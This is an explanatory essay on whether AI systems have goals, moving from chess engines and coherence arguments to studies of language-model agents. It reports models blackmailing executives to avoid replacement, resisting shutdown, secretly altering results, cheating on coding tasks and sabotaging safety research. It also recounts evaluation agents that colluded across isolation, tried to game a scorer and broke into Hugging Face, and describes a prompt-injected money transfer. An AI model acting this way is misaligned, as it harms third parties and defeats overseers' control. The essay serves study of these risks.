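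Soares says that an AI wants an outcome "in the behaviorist sense" if it causes that outcome from many starting points and despite many kinds of obstacles. He makes no claim about what the AI feels or how it works inside. In an example he borrows from Yudkowsky, nobody would say that a blender wants to blend apples, but we might if it spat out oranges, crawled to the pantry, filled itself with apples and plugged itself in. Soares also counts chess programs as showing a little of this behavior, because they can reliably reach checkmate however their opponent moves.

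He starts from the fact that a long task in the real world keeps running into surprises. A system that turned to a new target after each surprise would seldom reach its original one. A system that succeeds must therefore keep returning to some target and be good at removing many kinds of obstacles, including ones its makers never thought of. If people try to shut it down, they become another obstacle.

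Soares adds that the machine's target may not be the one its trainers chose. Humans came to want good meals, warm nights and admiring friends, which together led our ancestors to leave many descendants. People's use of birth control shows that they were not pursuing descendants as such. The CoinRun network had the same problem when it learned to run right instead of reaching the coin.

Yudkowsky and Soares restated the argument in their 2025 book and its supplements. *Resources for Chapter 3* defines wanting as behaving as though one wants things, by steering reliably towards certain outcomes, anticipating obstacles and adapting to change. *The Road to Wanting* traces this behavior from simple devices to animals. A rock rolling downhill gets stuck in the first hollow. A thermostat keeps a house between 70°F and 74°F in most weather, but if its thermometer sticks at 67°F, it runs the heater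 indefinitely.

Their next example is a digger wasp, which drags a cricket to her burrow, leaves it outside while she inspects the burrow, and then pulls it in. The entomologist Jean-Henri Fabre moved the cricket a few inches away during the inspection. The wasp dragged it back and inspected the burrow again, and Fabre reported repeating this forty times. In another colony of the same species, a wasp skipped the inspection after two or three repetitions. Yudkowsky and Soares speculate that a beaver can picture a leak in its dam, try some twigs, find them rotten and look for better ones. They think evolution kept producing this kind of flexibility because even a little planning can overcome obstacles that a fixed routine can't.

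*How could a machine end up with its own priorities?* is less certain about how much wanting a given task requires. It allows that an AI might cure Alzheimer's disease through some simple drug discoveries. It suggests that curing cancer is more likely to require a deep understanding of biology, and curing ageing a system that is dogged, strategic and goal-oriented. These are guesses, as the paper partly acknowledges, and nobody has a scale for measuring either the difficulty of a task or the doggedness of a system.

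Stockfish is an awkward case for this argument. On the board, it gets around obstacles better than any beaver, but as one reader of Soares's post objected, it does nothing if you tip over the board or refuse to move its pieces. Either a machine can plan many moves ahead without wanting anything, or Stockfish does want to win and we can't infer much about how a machine will treat people from the fact that it wants something.

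Soares can answer that chess is too self-contained to test his claim. Both players see the whole board and the rules never change, so a program can deal with every obstacle in the game without knowing that its operators exist. A machine running a building project would have to know about suppliers, weather and the people who can cancel the work. This is a good answer, but it means that a task's length matters less than how much of the world a system must understand and control to complete it.

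### Christiano's reply

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher who previously worked at OpenAI, objected that a system could be good at answering "Which action would maximize the expected amount of X?" without wanting X. He suggested asking it the same question about Y. If it answers that equally well, it may just have good methods for finding out which actions lead to which results.

Chess players use Stockfish in this way all the time. Someone studying an old game can ask for White's best move, then Black's best reply, and so on to the end. The program looks for moves that help White win, then for moves that help Black win, with equal skill and no conflict between the two. It has a powerful method for pursuing goals, but the user's question determines which side it pursues them for.

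Christiano accepted that one could define wanting so that such a system wants whatever someone has asked it for. But the owner could then change what it wants by asking for something else, while arguments about dangerous AI depend on people being unable to control what a system wants. He thought Soares's argument got most of its force from switching between these two meanings. He also thought AI systems were already getting better at long tasks, so their apparent lack of wants should count as evidence against the original prediction. He expected more capable systems to be more likely to want something, particularly reward or whatever had accompanied reward in training, but he did not think this had much to do with task length.

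Soares had argued elsewhere that nobody can write out a long plan in advance, because too many surprises are possible. Even in chess, no program could give its user a complete list of instructions before the game, because it has to evaluate each new position. Others replied that the user could ask the program again at each step.

A cheat at a chess tournament might consult Stockfish on a hidden phone before every move and always play what it recommends. Together they pursue a win in Soares's sense, but only because the cheat keeps consulting the program. If he loses his nerve and stops, Stockfish will do nothing to make him continue. This supports Christiano's point that the program's skill does not imply a goal of its own, though Soares is also right that the combination behaves as if it has one, which matters to the opponent. If a short script replaced the cheat, the combination would still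 pursue the win, and there would be no person who might lose his nerve and stop it.

A later review posted under Soares's article calls his main point important but not new. The reviewer notes that investors complain when AI doesn't pursue long tasks by itself, while people who worry about AI are relieved. The reviewer also lists three ways people might avoid the danger. A system that completes long tasks could also want to act with integrity, strongly enough to outweigh its other goals. Its wants could be structured so that turning on its owners never seems attractive. Or people could keep a human in the loop and decline to build systems that pursue long goals by themselves. Soares's argument does not rule out any of these, although each may be hard to achieve.

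### Money pumps and coherence

A more mathematical argument starts from the losses that inconsistent preferences can cause. Suppose a trading program prefers an oak chess set to a pine one, a pine set to an ash one, and an ash set to an oak one. It will pay $1 to swap its set for any it prefers. It starts with the ash set and $10.

| Exchange | Set it then holds | Money left |
|---|---|---|
| None yet | Ash | $10 |
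| Ash for pine | Pine | $9 |
| Pine for oak | Oak | $8 |
| Oak for ash | Ash | $7 |

After three exchanges, the program has its original set back and $3 less, and a dealer can repeat the cycle until the money runs out. Philosophers and economists call this a money pump. No set of scores could represent these preferences, because oak would have to score higher than pine, pine higher than ash, and ash higher than oak.

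Inconsistent probabilities can cause a similar loss. Suppose the program pays 60 cents for a ticket worth $1 if White wins a game, and another 60 cents for a ticket worth $1 if White doesn't. It spends $1.20 and is certain to get back only $1.

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, describes the general form of these arguments in *Coherence arguments do not imply goal-directed behavior*. An agent that departs from expected utility theory must be following a "dominated" strategy, meaning some other strategy never does worse and certainly does better in at least one situation. The trader, for example, would do better to refuse every exchange.

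Some people extend this argument to advanced AI. They argue that a very capable system would avoid such obvious losses, so it would roughly maximise expected utility, which seems to be the same as pursuing a goal. AI Impacts' *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* sets out the next step: systems that pursue goals very competently will probably be better than people at achieving them, which is a serious risk if their goals differ from ours.

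Shah's objection is that one can describe any behavior at all as maximising some utility function. Let *h* be a complete history of everything a system observes and does. Then define

*u*(*h*) = 1 if every action in *h* is the one the system would in fact take at that point, and 0 otherwise.

By this measure, whatever the system does is perfect. The AI Impacts article gives the example of a creature that just twitches on the ground. The creature maximises a function that assigns 1 to exactly those twitches, but nobody would say it was pursuing a goal.

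The trading program is also a perfect maximiser by this standard. A history in which it trades in circles and loses its money scores 1, and one in which it keeps its $10 scores 0. The money pump harms only a trader that cares how much money it ends up with, and consistency alone does not make a program care about that. Like Dennett's lectern, the program fits the description, but the description cannot be used to predict anything, because one must know what the program will do before writing the function. By contrast, a function that gives 1 for a win, a half for a draw and 0 for a loss is short, and one can use it to predict what a strong chess program will try to do in a new position.

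*Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* accepts Shah's argument as technically sound but argues that it misses an important connection between coherence and goals. Katja Grace, who wrote the AI Impacts article, thinks coherence arguments still imply some pressure towards goals. Selection could create such pressure. If developers test many trading programs and keep those that finish with the most money, a program that goes round the cycle three times will finish with $1 and lose to one that kept its $10. But the concern with money then comes from the developers, who chose the test, much as the value of a piece came from Samuel.

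Shah thinks people probably will build goal-directed systems, but he denies that a theorem about consistent choice proves they will. That seems correct, and it means the argument depends on what developers train their systems to do rather than on mathematics.

### What the critics dispute

Lance Fortnow, a theoretical computer scientist, reviewed Yudkowsky and Soares's book in *Computers Don't Want* (2025), a post on the blog *Computational Complexity*. He thinks of a computer as a Turing machine, an idealised device that follows simple instructions, reads and writes to a memory, and produces an output, and he argues that such a machine has no desires. Rice's theorem shows that no general method can determine from a program's code whether its output will have a given property. Fortnow warns against treating our failure to understand a program as evidence that it has desires. If an AI seems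 to pursue a goal, he attributes this to its training. He worries more about people who misuse AI or trust it too much.

Fortnow is right that complexity is not evidence of desire. The code and the numbers in Stockfish's network are enough to explain every move without assuming that it wants to win. But if training produced a machine that got around obstacles to keep itself running, it would do so even if its instructions fully explained why. One of Fortnow's readers asked whether human brains do anything other than compute. Another suggested that Dennett's intentional stance might be a better way to model some language models than the design stance people use for most programs. Fortnow's point about mechanism doesn't settle which stance gives better predictions.

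Boudry's objection that a deceptive language model has no stake in its deceptions is about whose interests a behavior serves. Stockfish complicates it slightly. Its developers test a change by having the new version play the old one many times, and they usually keep the change if the new version wins more often. In that sense, code that wins has more successors, as a moth with deceptive wing markings does. But the developers do the selecting, and a version gains nothing by resisting when someone closes it, so Boudry has good reason to expect no survival instinct in Stockfish. His argument is less reassuring about the numerical example above, in which the program had no interest in surviving but locked the power switch to win a game.

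An essay in The Hinternet, an online magazine, argues that Yudkowsky and Soares avoid the main question. In their book, they ask whether the chess engine Stockfish wants to win and answer, "That's between you and your dictionary." The essayist sees this as a retreat from the bold claim that AI will develop hostile intentions to the safer claim that it doesn't matter whether AI has intentions at all. The essayist argues that whether an AI is conscious and really wants things matters for prediction, and that much of the book makes sense only if machines will become conscious and have real wants.

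Feelings help us predict what people will do. A player who loves chess looks for games, gets tired after five hours, and may offer a draw because he feels sorry for a child. A player who has lost badly may want revenge. Stockfish does none of this, and it plays its thousandth game of the day as well as its first. If a machine did have such feelings, we should expect it to do things we couldn't predict from its objective alone, and some of those things might make it safer.

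But the argument about obstacles does not need these feelings. Yudkowsky and Soares reject the prediction that AI systems will turn on people out of resentment at working without pay, because nobody can assume that a machine has humanlike emotions. They also note that a promising young player who lost all passion for chess would be crippled as a competitor, while Deep Blue beat Kasparov without any passion. Its search kept its play directed at winning, as ambition does for a person. The essayist is therefore right that real wanting can matter for prediction, but it makes no difference to whether Stockfish will take an undefended queen.

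### Where the predictions differ

Dennett would say Stockfish wants to win, and Fortnow would say it doesn't. Yudkowsky and Soares would say it depends on how "want" is defined. All of them would expect Stockfish to take the queen and ignore the power cable, so this part of their disagreement is about what "want" means.

Other disagreements lead to different predictions. Soares says it would be a contradiction, or at least extremely surprising, for an AI to start succeeding at long, obstacle-filled tasks without showing more of this wanting behavior. Some of his readers expected AI to manage such tasks, including writing novels with careful foreshadowing, without any goal that carried over from one situation to another. If Fortnow is worried about the right things, most serious harm should come from people who gave bad instructions or relied on bad answers, and machines should rarely do harm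 that no one's instructions called for.

Christiano's reply suggests some direct tests comparing a system that pursues whatever someone asks for with one that has a standing goal of its own.

| Test | If it pursues only what people ask for | If it has a standing goal |
|---|---|---|
| The owner changes the goal halfway through | It works equally well on the new goal | It continues with the old goal, or does the new task badly |
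| The owner stops the task early | It stops | It tries to continue, if it can |
| Nobody gives it a task | It does nothing | It may start something by itself |
| An obstacle lies outside the task, such as a locked account | It reports the obstacle, unless the request covers it | It looks for a way around |

The last row is less decisive than the others, because a request for a result may seem to cover anything that helps achieve it. Someone who tells a machine to fill the reservoir "whatever it takes" has arguably asked it to get past the guard. A system could then harm the village while pursuing only what its owner asked for, so Christiano's distinction would offer the village little protection.

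Stockfish behaves like the first kind of system in every test, but it could hardly do otherwise, because it can't detect that anyone has stopped the game and has no action that would restart it. The tests are informative only for a machine that understands what its operators are about to do and has some way to prevent it.

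## Language models given a task, tools and a threat

Stockfish can't detect that someone is about to close it, but researchers have put language models in situations where they can detect a similar threat. In the best-known experiment, a model handling a company's email read that the company was about to replace it and that the executive in charge was hiding an affair. Many of the models tested threatened to expose him. A language model starts as a text predictor, so the aim behind the threat must have come from something people added later or from something the model had already picked up from its data.

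### From predicting text to taking actions

Developers first train a language model to predict what comes next in a large body of text, most of it written by people. Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026) explains why this also teaches the model about people. An angry customer writes a different message from a satisfied one, so the model needs some representation of anger to predict such messages well. At this stage, the model is a pure predictor, like the newspaper's program.

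Developers then teach the model to play a character, usually a helpful assistant. In a common method, people compare pairs of answers, a separate network learns to predict which answer they would prefer, and its prediction serves as the reward. Training adjusts the model to raise the average of

*r*(*x*, *y*) − β × ln(π(*y* | *x*) / π₀(*y* | *x*))

Here *r* is the reward for answer *y* to request *x*, π is the probability that the model now gives that answer, and π₀ is that probability before this stage. The second term discourages large changes from the model's earlier behavior. If β is 0.05 and an answer has become eight times as likely, its reward falls by 0.05 × ln 8, or about 0.10. As with the sluice controller, the reward is part of the training program, and the finished model may contain nothing that represents it. After training, the model tends to answer as a helpful assistant would,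 which includes following people's instructions.

No developer can specify how its assistant should behave in every situation. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, suggests that where behavior is unspecified, a model may rely on what it learned about human behavior, as a method actor relies on an understanding of the character. A model playing an assistant that is about to lose its job can draw on many examples of how people behave in that position.

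A language model becomes an agent when someone adds instructions, tools and a loop. *LLMs are Greedy Agents* (Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues, 2025) describes a simple example. The instructions described a room with five coloured buttons and set the model the goal of maximising its total reward. The model wrote out some reasoning and ended with a line such as "ACTION=green". Ordinary code searched the text for that pattern, pressed the green button in a simulation, added the result to a record of the game, and gave the longer record back to the model. Without the code, "ACTION=green" would have been only text. If the model named no valid button, the code pressed one at random, so the agent acted even when the model had not made a valid choice.

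The world model in such an agent comes mostly from predicting text. The choice rule is partly in the model, which gives each possible output a probability, and partly in the code, which picks an output and carries it out. The objective is harder to locate, because the network receives the instruction to maximise reward as more text, much as the sluice machine might receive the statement that floods are bad. The instruction guides the agent only because earlier training made the model inclined to follow such instructions. The person who writes the instructions therefore supplies a particular goal, but the agent is ready to pursue it because of its training, which also gives it other tendencies that aren't in the instructions.

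### Working out the answer and doing something else

In the button game, each button pays a random amount around an average that the player doesn't know. A player who always presses the best button so far may never find a better one. A standard method avoids this by giving each button a score:

score = average reward + √(2 ln *t* / *n*)

Here *t* is the total number of presses so far and *n* is the number of times the player has pressed that button. The second part is a bonus for buttons the player knows little about. It is infinite for a button the player hasn't pressed, so the method tries every button at least once.

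Schmied and colleagues asked Gemma 2 27B, a Google model with 27 billion adjustable numbers, to write down this method, calculate the scores and act on them. It played 64 games of 50 presses each, and 87 percent of its calculations identified the right button. Even when the calculation was correct, the model pressed the right button only 21 percent of the time. In 58 percent of these cases (64 percent according to the paper's introduction), it pressed the best button it had already tried. In one response, the model calculated that the untried buttons had infinite scores, wrote that it would explore them later, and pressed green, which it had already pressed seven times.

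The model clearly reached a conclusion without acting on it, as people who think knowledge is harmless would expect. But it kept playing. Like the patients who kept drawing from the worse decks of cards, it acted on a preference that its knowledge didn't correct. A model with this weakness could equally work out that an action would do harm and then take it.

The researchers then used reinforcement learning to train smaller versions of Gemma 2, with 2 billion and 9 billion adjustable numbers. The models wrote out their reasoning as before, and training strengthened the reasoning and choices that led to higher rewards. After 30,000 updates, the 2-billion version tried 12 percent more of the buttons. At tic-tac-toe, where a win counts as 1 and a loss as −1, its average result against a random opponent rose from 0.15 to 0.75. Adding a reward for pressing an untried button raised the share of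 buttons the model tried from about 50 to 70 percent.

Schmied and colleagues describe this as narrowing the gap between knowing and doing. Their evidence is indirect, because they measured the gap in the 27-billion-parameter model but trained only the smaller ones. The gap may be fairly specific to exploration. When the 27-billion-parameter model had to try every button before making its own choices, it played almost as well as the standard method, without further training.

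They tested only small and medium-sized models. They expected larger ones to behave similarly but did not show this. If reinforcement learning does teach models to act on their reasoning, it will teach them to act on harmful reasoning too. A developer who rewards an agent for completing tasks strengthens whatever reasoning helps the agent complete them, unless the reward also takes account of harm.

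### The company that planned to replace its assistant

In June 2025, Aengus Lynch and colleagues at Anthropic published *Agentic Misalignment*, which tested 16 leading language models in simulated offices. In the main scenario, the model acts as Alex, an email assistant at a fictional company. It learns from the company's messages that another AI system will soon replace it and that the chief technology officer in charge of the replacement is having an affair. Because the model can send emails, it could threaten to reveal the affair.

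The instructions could also give the model a goal, such as serving American interests, that conflicted with the company's plans. The researchers could vary this conflict and the threat of replacement separately. In other versions, they tested whether a model would leak confidential documents or cancel an emergency alert.

*Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter–Möbius Loops?* (Hryszko, 2026) gives blackmail rates of 79 to 96 percent. *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation* (2026) attributes blackmail, corporate spying or similar behavior to most but not all of the models, so that range probably covers the models most prone to blackmail. It also notes that the researchers had deliberately removed less harmful options. The rates therefore describe what models do when a harmful act is the only way to protect a goal, not how often an office assistant would blackmail someone.

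According to Hryszko, some models also used blackmail when their replacement would have the same goals. Russell's coffee robot would gain nothing by disabling the person if another robot were certain to bring the coffee just as quickly, so it would not do so. A language model might doubt the company's assurance about its replacement, or it might have some other tendency, such as imitating how a threatened employee behaves in a story.

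Telling the models not to do things such as jeopardise human safety made harmful acts less common but did not stop them. Models also blackmailed more often when they treated the situation as real in their written reasoning than when they treated it as a test. This counts against the view that the models were just playing along with an obvious fiction, although a model that suspects a test may behave well because it expects someone to be watching.

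Later experiments changed the scenario or used newer models. Gomez (2025), whose results Hryszko reports, gave ten models a way to raise concerns through a channel outside the company's control. Hryszko ran 3,000 trials on four models, changing only how the instructions described the model's relationship with people and keeping its goals and constraints the same. Anthropic tested an early, unreleased version of Claude Sonnet 4.5. Each experiment used its own set of scenarios, so the starting rates below can't be used to rank the models.

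| Models | Rate of blackmail or coercion | Rate after a change |
|---|---|---|
| Ten models tested by Gomez | 38.73% | 1.21% with an outside channel for concerns |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 41.5% | 19.0% with a different description of the relationship |
| Early Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 22% | Rare in the released version |

Gomez's result supports the view that the missing options mattered. Most of the blackmail disappeared once the models had another way to respond.

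Hryszko draws a bolder conclusion from his own experiment. He argues that developers train models both to please users and to suspect them, and that this contradiction makes models obliging until someone threatens their existence and coercive afterwards. He compares this to how children respond to a parent who both comforts and frightens them. Friendlier wording reduced coercion by Gemini 2.5 Pro by 22 percentage points when the model could write out its reasoning first, and by 7.4 points when it could not. But the results would look the same if the wording only reminded the model to behave well, and no other model in his experiment used coercion often enough to test the effect.

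Some of the other models Hryszko tested never used coercion, even though they received the same instructions and emails, so the prompt cannot be the whole explanation. But these models may not have worked out that they could threaten anyone, so a rate of zero is not necessarily a sign of good conduct.

### From a choice to a tool call

Jaipersaud and Creager (2026), in *Characterizing When Language Models Take Harmful Actions to Protect Their Assigned Goals*, separated a model's choice from the act that follows it. They tested one older open model, Qwen2.5-32B, on 252 conflicts, each pairing one of 14 goals with one of 18 harms. The model could keep the goal only by committing the harm.

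They began by asking the model to answer with a single letter. A language model calculates a number for each possible next word or letter, and the difference between the numbers for the two answers, *d*, determines how likely it is to choose harm:

*w* = 1 / (1 + e^(−*d*/τ))

The same curve gave the sluice controller's probability of opening the gate. The "temperature" τ, which the researchers set to 0.7, controls how often the model picks the less favoured answer.

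After the letter, the model had to use one of two tools, one that carried out the harm and one that declined. The researchers sometimes inserted the letter themselves, so that they could see what followed even a choice the model would rarely make. After the letter for harm, it took the harmful action about 98 percent of the time. After the letter for refusal, it did so about 3 percent of the time. The overall chance of a harmful action was therefore close to 0.034 + 0.947 × *w*, which gives these values:

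| Difference *d* | Chance of choosing harm | Chance of a harmful action |
|---|---|---|
| −2 | 0.05 | 0.09 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.51 |
| 2 | 0.95 | 0.93 |

In the button game, a model often failed to choose the option it had calculated was best. In this experiment, the model nearly always acted on a choice once it had written it down. Together, the results suggest that models are more likely to fail at choosing what they have worked out is best than at acting on their choice, although the two experiments used different models and very different tasks.

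Jaipersaud and Creager also asked the model which of two goals would be worse to lose and which of two harms was more severe. They used the answers to place each goal and each harm on a scale. The model was more likely to cause harm when the goal was more important, and more likely to refuse when the harm was more severe. Each goal or harm had roughly the same effect whatever it was paired with. This rule accounted for about 56 percent of the variation in conflicts that the researchers had held back. The sluice machine made the same kind of trade-off between a full reservoir and a penalty for the flood. The language model behaved to a fair extent as though it had such scores too, although nobody had given it any.

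How the researchers presented a conflict also affected how often the model chose harm. They first presented 94 of the conflicts as short fictional scenarios that contained all the facts. The model chose harm in 47.8 percent of its responses when it described its next action in a sentence, and in 73.8 percent when it had to issue a command to a tool. The researchers then put the same conflicts into a simulated mailbox.

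| What the model had at the start | Runs that ended in harm |
|---|---|
| The relevant messages, and a statement that only the harmful act would save the goal | 45.3% |
| The relevant messages only | 25.4% |
| A mailbox to search | 2.8% |

The last rate, 2.8 percent, covers all the mailbox runs, including the 84 percent in which the model never reached a decision either way. The model refused in only a small part of the runs that didn't end in harm. Among the runs in which it did reach a decision, about one in six ended in harm. A model that was better at searching a mailbox would reach the decision more often, and the 2.8 percent figure doesn't show what it would then do.

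### Who supplied the motive?

An essay in Quanta Magazine objects that experiments like these reveal more about the experimenters than about the machines. One example is the famous story that GPT-4, an OpenAI model, hired a person online to solve a visual puzzle and claimed to have poor eyesight. People who repeated the story seldom mentioned that researchers had told the model to hire someone and had given it a false name and a credit card.

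The essay's other main example comes from Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deception. Hinton had told an audience that a chatbot copied itself to another server because it didn't want to be shut down. The transcripts show that the researchers had told the chatbot to advance renewable energy "at all cost" and added that "Nothing else matters". They also gave it emails explaining that the company no longer shared this aim and was therefore going to shut the chatbot down. According to the essay, the chatbot cared about being shut down only because a person had told it to care.

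This is a strong objection to the claim that the chatbot had an instinct to survive. The prompt set a goal and ruled out all competing concerns, which is roughly what Russell did when he gave the coffee robot a reward for coffee and none for people. Self-preservation could follow from those instructions alone, as Hinton himself argued when Quanta Magazine asked about it.

But the prompt supplied only the goal, not the harmful way of reaching it. *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation* describes a similar test in which a model's assigned goal conflicted with what the user wanted. In 19 percent of runs, the model appeared to do the user's task but secretly altered the results to serve the assigned goal. Samuel would have called this a subsidiary intention, derived from the programmer's. That description is fair, but the user still gets altered results. People who deploy agents also give them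 goals, sometimes in emphatic language. Melanie Mitchell, who is sceptical that these systems want anything, told the magazine that a system with access to someone's bank account could do catastrophic damage even if it was only playing a role.

The objection also fails to explain harmful behavior when a model had no assigned goal to protect. Gomez found that two models, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok-4, used sensitive information to pressure people even when their goals did not conflict with the company's and nobody was about to restrict or replace them. The cases in which a model blackmailed someone despite being promised a replacement with the same goals are weaker evidence against the objection, because the model still had a goal and might have distrusted the promise.

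In such cases, the scenario could supply a motive of a sort, even if the experimenters don't state it as a goal. An office with few emails, one secret and one deadline resembles the opening of a thriller, and a model trained on human writing has learned how thrillers continue. But the model must also be inclined to continue the story by acting it out, and some of the models in Hryszko's experiment never did.

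Training can also give a model a motive. Hryszko describes an experiment in which Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025) trained models on coding tasks with loopholes that let them earn reward by cheating. The models learned to cheat, and some of what they learned carried over to other situations, where they pretended to share their trainers' aims and sabotaged AI safety research, although the training had rewarded only cheating at code. A one-line change in how the instructions described the cheating reduced this wider misbehavior by 75 to 90 percent, so the effect of the training still depended heavily on how the model interpreted its situation.

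### Shutdown and unclear instructions

If models had a drive to stay on, clearer instructions alone should not remove it. Palisade Research, which studies dangerous AI behavior, set models a series of maths problems and told them partway through that asking for the next problem would shut them down. Some models interfered with the shutdown. Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* rebuilt the test with the company's Gemini 2.5 Pro to find out why.

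They ran each version of the test 1,000 times and counted the model as complying only if it immediately asked for the next problem. By this strict standard, a model that first tried to hand in the answers it already had did not count as complying.

| What the model was told | Complied at once |
|---|---|
| Solve the problems, with no advance mention of shutdown | 7% |
| A shutdown message may come, and you must allow it | 84% |
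| Allowing shutdown takes priority over all other instructions | 100% |
| The same, and you will be wiped and replaced by a newer model | 100% |
| Solve the problems, with the shutdown message only after the work is finished | 100% |

When the model failed to comply after the advance warning, it wrote in its reasoning that it needed to finish the task or save its progress. In most of those runs, it also raised the possibility that the shutdown message was part of the puzzle. The researchers concluded that the model had received two conflicting instructions and could not determine which took priority. With the clearest instructions, OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini also did not resist shutdown in any of 500 runs.

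In its follow-up paper, *Shutdown Resistance in Reasoning Models*, Palisade told models that allowing shutdown "should take priority over literally any other instruction". This clearer wording reduced resistance but did not always end it. Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish (2026) extended the work to more than 100,000 trials on 13 models in *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs*. Some models interfered with shutdown up to 97 percent of the time despite an explicit instruction not to. Models were also less likely to obey this instruction when it was in the system prompt, the block of standing instructions that comes before a user's messages. This is surprising because developers generally put their most important rules there.

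In Google DeepMind's own version of the test, Palisade's clarified wording worked less well than the wording its researchers had written. The phrasing of an instruction can therefore determine whether a model resists. This makes a strong drive to survive unlikely in Gemini 2.5 Pro, since a threat to wipe the model should have provoked such a drive but had no effect. It also means that an operator cannot assume that a clear instruction will prevent resistance. Even with no failures in 1,000 runs, the true failure rate could be up to about 0.3 percent, and the researchers expected that resistance could return in a modified test.

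One reader of the DeepMind post thought the researchers had drawn the wrong lesson. The reader argued that the model did reason that staying on would help it finish, and that the clearer instruction merely outweighed that reasoning. Developers could use an instruction to counter one harmful shortcut, the reader said, but they could not list every shortcut in advance. One of the researchers replied that the model had a reason to resist only because shutdown would stop this particular task, and that the test provided no evidence of a general tendency toward self-preservation. The reader answered that a general tendency would be the same reasoning applied to more tasks.

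Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted shutdown every time once its work was done, as the coffee robot would. But unlike the robot, it had an instruction that could outweigh its task. LeCun's safeguard terms can therefore be sentences, if training has made the model give them enough weight.

### Patterns that work like emotions

In the tests so far, researchers inferred a model's motives from its behavior. Anthropic's researchers searched Claude Sonnet 4.5's internal activity for patterns that correspond to emotions. They listed 171 emotion words, had the model write short stories about characters who felt each emotion, and recorded its activity as it read the stories back. This gave them a characteristic pattern for each emotion.

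To check that the patterns responded to meaning and not just to emotional words, the researchers wrote messages from a user who had taken Tylenol and wanted advice, changing only the dose. As the dose rose to a life-threatening level, the "afraid" pattern became more active and the "calm" pattern less active.

They then changed the patterns directly, a technique called steering. If *h* is the list of numbers in one layer of a network and *v* is the pattern for an emotion, the researcher replaces *h* with

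*h* + α*v*

A positive α strengthens the pattern and a negative α weakens it. The model receives the same text in both cases, so any difference in what it writes comes from the change to its internal numbers.

In the blackmail scenario, the pattern for "desperate" rose as the early version of Sonnet 4.5 reasoned about how little time it had left, and fell once it went back to ordinary emails. Strengthening this pattern raised the rate of blackmail above the usual 22 percent, and strengthening "calm" lowered it. Moderately strengthening "angry" also made blackmail more common, but strengthening it further led the model to reveal the affair to the whole company, so it could no longer use the secret as a threat. Weakening "nervous" also increased blackmail.

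The result for nervousness counts against trying to make a machine safe by leaving out fear, because the pattern seems to have been restraining the model. Weakening it left the model's other tendencies in place, as losing a bodily warning did for players in the card game.

A second experiment gave the model programming tasks that it could not complete honestly. The "desperate" pattern grew stronger with each failed attempt and peaked when the model considered cheating. Strengthening the pattern made the model cheat more often. Sometimes it did so while its written reasoning stayed calm and methodical, so someone who read only the reasoning would have had no warning.

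These patterns fit the definition of functional states because changing them changes what the model does. They differ from moods in the usual sense because, as Anthropic found, they mostly represent whichever emotion is relevant to the next piece of text. Anthropic also found that they come from the original training on human writing, and that later training adjusts when they become active. In its experiments on one version of one of its own models, more desperation made blackmail more likely, but the experiments don't show that desperation is necessary for blackmail.

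A state without an emotional name can also have this kind of influence. In *TrustMI*, Lasnier, Froger and colleagues (2026) used steering to change how much six models trusted the people and documents they dealt with. In one test, the model Qwen 3.5 27B was adding up a user's spending when it found a message hidden in the bank records telling it to send money to a stranger. It sent the money when steered towards more trust, but ignored the message and finished the sum when steered towards less. The researchers defined trust as willingness to rely on claims the model could not check, and made no claim about what the model experienced.

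Anthropic also says that its results do not show whether a model feels anything. The "desperate" pattern first became active when the model read the executive's pleas to keep the affair quiet, and only later over the model's own situation. If activity in the pattern were enough for feeling, the model would have to feel the desperation of everyone it read about. That seems unlikely, but the model might still feel something when the pattern concerns the character it is playing. More steering experiments of this kind cannot settle the question, because they measure how the pattern affects behavior, and the pattern could raise the rate of blackmail just as much whether or not the model felt desperate.

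## The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face

The blackmail tests were set in fictional offices and harmed nobody. In July 2026, during an OpenAI evaluation, about 700 AI agents took part in an attack on a real company, Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. The agents ran their own programs on its servers and copied some of its private code and data. OpenAI had not asked them to do anything involving Hugging Face.

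On 26 August, OpenAI published a technical report on the incident, and METR, an organisation that studies what AI systems can do and how they behave, published an independent investigation. In METR's report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) examined about 1,300 transcripts, each recording one agent's actions and the reasoning it wrote as it worked. The transcripts show, step by step, how a test exercise led to an attack on a company unconnected to the test.

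### Exercises with no solution

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a set of 898 exercises in breaking into software. In each exercise, an agent gets a program with a known flaw and must retrieve a "flag", a piece of data that proves it got in. Under the instructions, the agent had to use that flaw and would fail if it got the flag any other way. OpenAI turned off the safeguards that normally block this kind of work so that it could measure the most its models could do. About 95 percent of the agents in the attack ran on a research model that OpenAI had trained to be highly persistent and did not intend to release. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a publicly available model.

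Some of the exercises are unintentionally impossible, because the known flaw offers no way to reach the flag. ExploitGym's creators estimate the share at 30 to 40 percent. OpenAI found that no model had solved 198 of the exercises. Those 198 make up 22 percent of the test but 93 percent of the exercises that agents discussed once they began to communicate. An unsolved exercise was about 47 times as likely to come up as one that a model had solved.

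From 7 July, OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents that it meant to keep isolated from one another. On 8 July, an agent that had decided its exercise was impossible found that it could leave messages in a system all the agents used, and it posted a request for help. Other agents found the message and replied. By the end of 13 July, about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files.

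### From the flag to Hugging Face

Within an hour of the first message, one agent suggested a way to work out the flags without breaking into anything, and another later confirmed that it worked. The agents could have submitted those flags and received full marks, because OpenAI's version of the test checked only whether the flag was correct. But they had read the ExploitGym paper and concluded that a scorer would also read their transcripts and reject any flag obtained the wrong way.

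This mistake led to a series of instrumental goals. To pass, an agent needed to make its flag look legitimate, and knowing how the scorer worked would help. Records of earlier test runs might show this, and Hugging Face might have them in private datasets. On 10 July, an agent found working Hugging Face login details exposed on the internet and shared them with the others. The next morning, the same agent found a way to make the company's servers release data they weren't supposed to release. Hundreds of agents stopped what they were doing and joined in.

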